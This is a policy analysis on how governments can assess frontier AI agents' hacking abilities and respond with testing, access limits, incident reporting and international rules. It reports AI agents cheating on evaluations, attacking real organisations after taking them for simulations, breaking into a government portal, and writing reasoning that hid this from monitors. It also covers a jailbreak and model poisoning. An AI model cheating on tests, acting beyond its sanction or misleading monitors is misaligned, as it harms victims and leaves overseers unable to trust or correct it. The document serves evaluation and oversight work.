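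Agents try to cheat more often than they succeed. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

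Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the agent did. AISI does this by hand for every capability result it publishes, which takes time. CAISI had too many records for that, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known tricks with examples of each. OpenAI also blocks websites that contain answers and writes new tests that it never publishes. But private tests are expensive and outsiders can't check them, and blocking websites removes a resource a real attacker would have.

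An easier first step is to score the test twice, counting suspicious runs first as successes and then as failures. OpenAI did something similar with deep research. The agent stayed below the company's High threshold for cybersecurity even when OpenAI included contaminated attempts, so the contamination could not have changed the rating.

Looking things up can also lower a score unfairly. ChatGPT agent got 91.4% on a test of factual questions, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. When OpenAI checked by hand, it found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key.

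### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A model may fail a test because it ran out of computing time, had poor tools or refused to help. OpenAI treats its dangerous-capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability.

AISI has shown that raising agents' computing limit changes both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. If an institute triples the limit per attempt between two rounds of tests, some of the improvement will come from the higher limit. To separate that from improvement in the model, the institute also has to run the new model at the old limit.

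Testers can look for weak elicitation by testing an agent with several token budgets. Suppose it completes an attack in 10% of attempts with 10 million tokens, 20% with 30 million and 30% with 100 million. The score is still rising, so the testers should report "at least 30%". If the last two results were both 20%, a bigger budget would probably add little, although a better scaffold might still raise the score.

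Ten attempts on a cyber range cost $850, at $85 each. With ten times the tokens they would cost about $8,500, which a government can easily afford for an important decision. Skilled testers are harder to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products, which a small team working for two weeks before a launch can't match.

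Every test shows only a lower bound on what an agent can do, so that caveat can't justify a higher rating by itself. The assessor should explain how much better the agent would have to do to warrant the higher rating. An agent that fails at the last step of an attack may need only a slightly better prompt, but one that never gets past the second machine probably needs much more.

### Models that recognise a test

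A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. When Apollo Research evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo concluded that the results could not reliably show how well the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Singapore Consensus recommends removing clues that give a test away, but this is difficult. When AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was, the agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

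It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models attacked real organisations because they believed they were in a simulation. The company based this conclusion on the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5, for example, treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

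By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Researchers restarted the model from different points in the record and edited the evidence it saw (Anthropic, 2026). Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to copies of the model without the earlier conversation, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

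That reasoning can also mislead AI monitors. When Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the written reasoning. An assessor can run the same check by reviewing each record with and without the reasoning, which takes roughly twice as much work as a single review.

Rebuilding the situation takes more work and gives less certain results. In Anthropic's simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overestimate how often they would take such actions on real systems. Testers could make the simulation more convincing by connecting it to the real internet, but the July incidents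 show that this is dangerous.

### Testing the product that people will use

Testing a model on its own can miss both the abilities and the protections that the product adds. Browsing and code tools let the model do more, but the product may also restrict those tools. For instance, OpenAI stopped its deep research agent from constructing its own web addresses, because a hijacked agent could have sent a user's password to an attacker by hiding it in one.

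Assessors usually need two sets of results, one for the model with good tools and no safeguards, and one for the complete product with the filters and permissions that ordinary users get. The first is needed because a determined attacker may get close to that setup. Testing both doubles much of the work, and outside assessors need the developer's help to switch the safeguards off.

Where possible, assessors should use evidence from the system under attack to judge whether an attack succeeded. Booz Allen, a consultancy, set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. This avoids relying on the agents' accounts of their results, which they may invent. The firm has a commercial interest in stronger cyber defences, so its call for immediate action needs independent support.

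Products can also change during a test, as SecureBio found with ChatGPT agent. Testers can catch such changes with little effort by asking the agent a few control questions at the start and end of each day, chosen because it normally gets them right. If the developer supplies a version that stays the same throughout the test, someone should still repeat a sample of the tests on the version that customers receive.

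Small differences between versions of a model can matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without it did slightly worse in tests at the time, but within the normal variation between runs. Staff found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the extra training was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. Newer versions are not always safer. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

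### Broken tasks and missing human comparisons

Sometimes a task is impossible because the testers set it up wrongly. If five of 50 tasks have no solution, even a perfect agent will score only 90%. An agent given an impossible task may also try to get around it in ways the testers didn't intend. In one earlier AISI test with an unsolvable task, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

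Before any agent starts, someone should complete each task by the intended route and check which networks the test machine can reach. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to finish a cyber range, that work costs $2,000, about as much as 24 agent attempts. Testers can then save the expert's solution as a script and rerun it cheaply whenever they change the range.

Testers often skip the human comparison because it costs even more. Having ten experts attempt that range would cost $20,000, while ten agent attempts cost $850. Without the comparison, a score may mean very little. For example, ChatGPT agent scored above 20% on OpenAI's long biology questions for every stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI doesn't give a human score for that test, so readers can't tell whether 20% is close to an expert's level or far below it.

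A government can reduce the cost of comparing models with people by testing people on a random sample of the tasks and reusing their results for several models. It will need new results when the tasks change. OpenAI replaced many of its hacking puzzles in 2025, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set. The company reran two older models to compare them with ChatGPT agent, and it would have had to retest people as well to keep a human comparison.

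### Harm that a single test can't show

Most tests examine one agent at a time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents behave differently when they work in a chain. The paper's workshop of 30 experts recommended tracing how one agent's failure might cause further failures. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and trying each pair on 20 tasks takes 900 runs, which would still miss a failure that occurs only when three agents interact. A ministry can learn more by testing the actual group together on a few typical jobs. Anthropic, whose four incidents each involved agents working alone, is now adding tests with several agents.

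A person can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. GAO notes that generative AI can't easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. A test that scores each answer separately will therefore miss the harm. Testers can instead have a team carry out a harmless project with a similar structure, using only ordinary-looking requests, and ask specialists to grade the assembled result.

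Developers can look for harmful projects by reviewing everything an account does over several weeks, but this reduces users' privacy and produces many false alarms. Suppose ten of a million accounts are running harmful projects, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will catch nine harmful accounts and flag about 1,000 innocent ones. Someone who spreads the work across several companies' models may still escape detection.

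Modification after release is mainly a problem for open-weight models. AISI tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models made them safer. It did, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Testers should therefore retrain the model themselves and measure it again. That takes computing power and expertise, and someone else may later retrain the model more effectively than the testers did.

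Further training can also change how an agent behaves. When Anthropic simulated the break-in at Hugging Face, none of its current models attacked the simulated company, but an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8, which researchers had trained to seek high scores by cheating, attacked in 38% of runs. Assessors could not have used a good result for the original model to predict how this version would behave.

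### Models and results that outsiders can't see

Assessors often test a model just before its release, when the developer's staff may already have been using it for months. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers also increasingly use AI to supervise their own AI, including in safety tests, so even the people in charge may struggle to check that supervision.

An assessment should begin when staff first give a model broad access, and it should cover the monitoring as well as the model. AISI has started to test the monitors that AI companies use internally. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents. METR will have wide access to records and to staff, who may share confidential information. Such access takes company time and creates another way for secrets to leak.

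Secrecy can also leave the developer without the information it needs. OpenAI judged that deep research couldn't meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but it couldn't assess certain steps because it had no classified information. It said a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. When governments keep test results secret, outsiders can't check claims such as the one about Mythos and classified systems.

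Officials may also hear only about the striking results. Suppose an agency runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model. If each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. If only that result leaks, the model will look dangerous. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing how many tests it ran, how often the model succeeded and how much human help it had. It can keep the details classified and ask a second team with security clearance to check them. But publishing the numbers will reveal a little about what the agency can test, and cleared specialists are scarce.

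### What a few incidents can show

In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The runs were not independent, because later agents reused an earlier one's accounts. A 95% Wilson confidence interval that ignores this puts the true rate between about 4.5% and 14.4%. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%. The figure of 40 is illustrative, because nobody has published an estimate of how strongly the runs affected one another.

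The 8.2% also combines very different models. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol account for all ten affected runs. The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs, but this doesn't show that they are safe. If each run has a chance p of producing an event, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

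p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit for 44 runs is about 7%, assuming all five models share the same rate. If each model had about nine runs and the assessor considered the models separately, the limit for each would be about 28%.

The same rule helps with other clean results. Deep research resisted all 197 attempts in one of OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, which still allows a failure rate of about 1.5%. ChatGPT agent passed all eight manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data, which allows a rate of about 31%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 38% here, because it becomes inaccurate for very small samples.)

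Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, which would cost $255,000 at $85 per run. Even then, an agency whose agents carry out 50,000 tasks a month could still have up to 50 failures a month. It therefore can't rely on testing alone to protect it from rare failures.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed, and it warns that this can make the intervals too narrow. Suppose a model always solves six of ten problems and always fails the other four. This method gives a score of 60% with no uncertainty. If the ten problems are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the true share of those tasks the model can solve could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

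Anthropic and AISI counted different things, so their incident rates can't be compared directly. Anthropic's July review looks much more reassuring because it found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's.

| | AISI's tests | Anthropic's July review |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems |
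| Number found | 10 runs | 3 incidents, covering 6 runs |
| Runs examined | 122 runs with open internet access | 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access |
| Instructions | No warning to leave real people alone | A false statement that there was no internet access |
| Search method | Automated scan and expert review | AI search that missed a fourth incident |

Most of the problem with these comparisons comes from the number of runs examined, which should include only runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to do harm. If 2,000 of Anthropic's runs combined a working internet connection with a task that the agent couldn't finish normally, the six affected runs would give a rate of 0.3%. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate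 of about one in 120 million. This rate is lower because the company added a huge number of records in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer.

Anthropic warned that its incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". A fair comparison would run both sets of models on the same tasks, with the same instructions, internet access and definition of an incident.

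An assessor can also have two teams search separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many incidents both missed. If one team finds eight incidents, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The teams have found ten between them, so about two are probably missing. This assumes that the teams miss incidents independently, which is doubtful if both use the same AI model to search.

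### The lack of accepted criteria

Many tests exist, but GAO found in November 2026 that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. Evaluators don't agree on which tests to use or what score should cause concern.

The problem affects defence as much as attack. Suppose one AI tool detects 95% of attacks and raises 500 false alarms a day, while another detects 85% and raises five. Each supplier can claim that its product is better. A ministry with a large security team might prefer the first tool, but a small port would soon ignore its alarms.

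Governments that don't measure these things themselves depend on what developers and suppliers tell them. Cybersecurity Dive's report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of experts quotes a warning that the US government is "left to take capability claims on faith rather than measurement".

Common criteria would make results easier to compare and make it harder for a developer to choose the most flattering score. But developers might train their models to do well on an official test, and the test could be out of date within months. A single pass mark would also be wrong for some users, since a hospital and an intelligence agency face different attackers. For now, it is more realistic to agree on what every assessment must report, because evaluators can use the same form even when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

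### A one-page form

The form below follows the Singapore Consensus in recording the exact system, the test conditions and the assumptions behind the verdict. The assessor should state confidence separately from the size of the threat, because weak evidence can point to a serious danger.

Every verdict also needs an expiry date. For judgements about what criminals can do, three months is a sensible default, because an open-weight model completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI first reported that a closed model had done so. Jenkins and colleagues also ask when an update, a new configuration or a new tool should require fresh approval. A verdict should expire early if any of these changes could affect the result.

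The example considers whether the open-weight model Kimi K3 would help a criminal gang take over a port's office network.

| Entry | What to write | Example, dated 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, tools, budget and safeguards | Kimi K3 with its original weights, working as a single agent with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its safeguards don't stop attacks. |
| Actor | Aim, skills, money and likely number of attempts | A gang that wants a ransom, can already enter networks and launder money, and can afford hundreds of attempts. |
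| Comparison | What the actor would use otherwise | The same gang with ordinary hacking tools and no AI. No published test makes this comparison. |
| Evidence | Results with counts, sources and known faults | In tests by AISI and CAISI, the agent took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts (95% interval 0.3% to 45%). It started inside the network and faced no defenders. Official reports show criminals using other cheap open models. |
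| Verdict and confidence | The judgement, and how strongly the evidence supports it | The model probably lets the gang attack more ports with poor security (moderate confidence). It probably can't take over a well-monitored port without expert help (low confidence). |
| Expiry date | A date, and any event that ends the verdict sooner | 5 March 2027, or the release of a stronger open-weight model or a much better scaffold for this one. |
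| What would change the verdict | Results chosen before the next test | More concern if the agent succeeds in at least three of 20 attempts against live defenders. Less concern if similar hackers without AI do equally well for the same cost. |

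## Choose a policy response and weigh its costs

A government that accepted the assessment of Kimi K3 would still have to decide how to respond. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but officials could help ports fix their weak passwords. Officials have more choices with a closed model that hasn't been released, since they can ask to test it first or limit who may use it. Most of the measures a government might copy date from 2026, and hardly anyone has studied their effects. A government should therefore decide, before adopting a measure, what result would show that it works.

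### Testing before release

Testing a model before release reduces the chance that the public gets access to a dangerous ability nobody outside the company has measured. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which adds a process that covers only cybersecurity.

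*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A company that gives its partners two months with a model could therefore show it to the government three months before releasing it to the public.

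The whole scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

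The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the start date, reports *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A good result would therefore reveal little about the risks of biological weapons or unsanctioned actions.

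The best argument for government testing is that officials know things developers don't. OpenAI, for example, couldn't fully assess the nuclear risks of its deep research system without classified information. Early access also gives agencies time to prepare. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days of early access is too short. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also give spies a new target. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes a critic who asked what the government proposed to do with a model it received 30 days early.

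Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make testing compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a laboratory could examine models that only its staff use. A review tied to release would miss these models, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But the government would need a standard for deciding what to block, and evaluators don't yet agree on one even for cyber ability.

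A government could check its testers by giving them a model with a dangerous ability that only the organisers know about. If the team can't find it in 30 days, a clean result on a real model is weak evidence that the model is safe. Officials could also publish how many models they tested and how often a developer changed its safeguards or delayed a release as a result. If no developer has done either after 20 models, the scheme is probably not worth the money.

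### Restricting access: the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Restricting access is meant to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Ten days after the US government ruled out licensing under the executive order, it required licences for two models under a different law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on the public version, Fable. Only selected partners could use Mythos, for cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so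 it switched off both models worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

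Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

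Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can check it because the other models were publicly available. If the result is right, the directive took almost no capability away from attackers.

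The government still had some reason for caution. On that Friday, officials could not rule out that someone would widen the jailbreak, and the underlying model had unusually strong hacking skills. Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

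#### Was access to the model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the directive's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company of a new licence requirement. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by listed countries, although the directive covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

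The dispute is over whether a user receives controlled technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's parameters. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it.

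The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. It could also argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered it. One company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, with the legal question still unsettled.

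#### How access returned and what the shutdown cost

On 26 June Commerce let a first group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

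Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

These gains are real, but the government might have achieved them without a shutdown. Defenders who used Mythos to find flaws lost access to it for two weeks, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer. Other companies learned that a model built into their products could become unavailable on a Friday evening. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Kahn's readers that Chinese-born researchers may also leave American laboratories for China as a result.

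In a letter to Commerce on 18 June, four members of the House asked whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, whether open-weight models had it too, and what criteria would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A government should be able to answer such questions before it acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable jailbreak would score very low on the first point. Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, because the developer loses money when the score is high.

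Officials could check whether a restriction works by having a team attack a test network with the restricted model and then with the best alternative still on sale. If the team does equally well with both, the restriction hurts defenders without hindering attackers.

### Waiting periods and capability limits

A developer can also create danger by moving so fast that nobody understands one model before it helps to build the next. Amodei therefore proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. The length is reasonable, since OpenAI took about two months in 2026 to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.

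OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

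perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

Perplexity takes few resources to measure and doesn't depend on a particular dangerous task. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit based on perplexity to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. AISI's range tests support the first objection, because Mythos Preview got further into a network when it could use more tokens, although its perplexity would have been the same. A perplexity limit would need tests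 of agents alongside it.

The main objection to any wait is that rivals won't wait. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a wait of two to three months delayed the next American model by the same amount, it would use up roughly 30% to 75% of that lead. A second wait could use up the rest. The loss might be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models and followers who learn from the leaders' models would slow down too.

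Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Fixed compliance costs can keep out competitors. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a small company may release a powerful open-weight model. The charge is less convincing against the waiting period, which would hold back Anthropic as much as any other company.

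A waiting period is worthwhile if evaluators use it to find serious faults they had missed. If they find none in several consecutive periods, the government should shorten the wait. The case for a longer wait gets stronger if evaluators find such faults every time.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports help others prevent the same problem. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, but other agencies could still learn from the case that an agent may look for the real page when a test page is broken.

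The White House responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The task force builds on an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump has called it "morally binding".

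*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

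At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, the group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some legal protection. It lets them exchange information about threats and shields defensive monitoring from wiretap rules. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies' lawyers may tell security staff to stop sharing information just as AI-assisted attacks increase.

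Of the American rules covered here, only state laws can compel a developer to report. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
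| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the visa applications and the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. A deadline also doesn't help until someone notices the problem. A 72-hour rule covering the Medicare breach would have produced a report by early September at the latest, but not in June, when the breach happened.

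Companies have good reasons not to report incidents, since doing so can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. According to the software company Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This should produce more reports, but it could also excuse carelessness. A sensible compromise is to protect companies from penalties for minor faults they disclose promptly, while still letting victims sue for real damage.

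More reports in the first year would be a good sign, even though the headlines would look worse. A better measure is the share of known incidents that outsiders discover. Constantin notes that in 2026 companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If the share discovered by outsiders fell from 60% this year to 10% next year, reporting would probably be working.

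### Strengthening defence

Better defence reduces the harm from an attack no matter which model the attacker uses. The June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to covered frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Separately, it told prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI agents, which may deter amateurs in the United States but not foreign intelligence services.

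Early access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them. If defenders get a model 30 days before its public release, and open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the release, defenders have a head start of five to eight months on attackers who rely on open models, but only 30 days on anyone who can get past the closed model's safeguards.

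Repairing flaws may take longer than finding them. Suppose the clearinghouse learns of 1,000 flaws a month and software makers repair 300. After six months it would hold a list of 4,200 unrepaired flaws, which a hostile state would want to steal. A small hospital may also have nobody to install the repairs. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027. Without money for hospital staff to install repairs, more scanning could make things worse.

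Governments can also use their buying power to improve security at AI laboratories. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) worries about model poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves when it receives a hidden signal. He cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters. He wants the Pentagon to buy only from developers that meet standards against poisoning. He also wants the antitrust authorities to confirm that laboratories may share information about threats. Purchasing rules are quick to introduce but don't bind companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon, so Mahmood also suggests that Congress set minimum standards.

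The strongest argument for relying on existing security practice is that governments can stop most current attacks without a new law or an agreement with China, if the NCSC is right about how much good practice prevents. But many organisations still neglect the basics, so a government that chooses this approach has to pay for them or require them. Good security practice also doesn't address the risk from biological weapons.

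Officials can measure the results fairly easily. They could track how many days small hospitals and utilities take to install an urgent software fix, and hire a team to attack a random sample of these organisations each year with the best open-weight agent. If the team's success rate doesn't fall, the programme is buying tools that nobody uses.

### International rules

An agent can attack a country where neither its developer nor its user is based, as Australia found. Britain wants to address this during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It does not yet bind any country. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on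 AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, but a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

Governments can agree on broad principles more easily than on laws, and even a shared contact list for incidents would have helped OpenAI, which reported the Medicare breach to a general inbox. But a government could sign the compact without changing its practices. The compact's value depends largely on whether independent inspectors are given access to laboratories and whether a country that learns of an incident must tell the victims.

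The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act (2024), which has no separate category for agents but applies to them in two ways. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, including when the model runs an agent. Organisations that use an agent for certain sensitive tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, also face rules for high-risk systems, on a separate and later timetable. The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models from August 2026.

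The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry's own agents can fall outside it. It also fits agents awkwardly, because a company may buy a model from one firm, a scaffold from another and tools from dozens more, and each supplier can blame the others for an unsanctioned action. Constantin reports that EU leaders who met in Dublin in November were thinking about agents.

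China's government promotes agents heavily. The State Council's *AI Plus* plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) place duties on companies that offer these services to the public in China. They don't cover what someone in another country does with a downloaded Chinese model, which is the main security concern for other governments.

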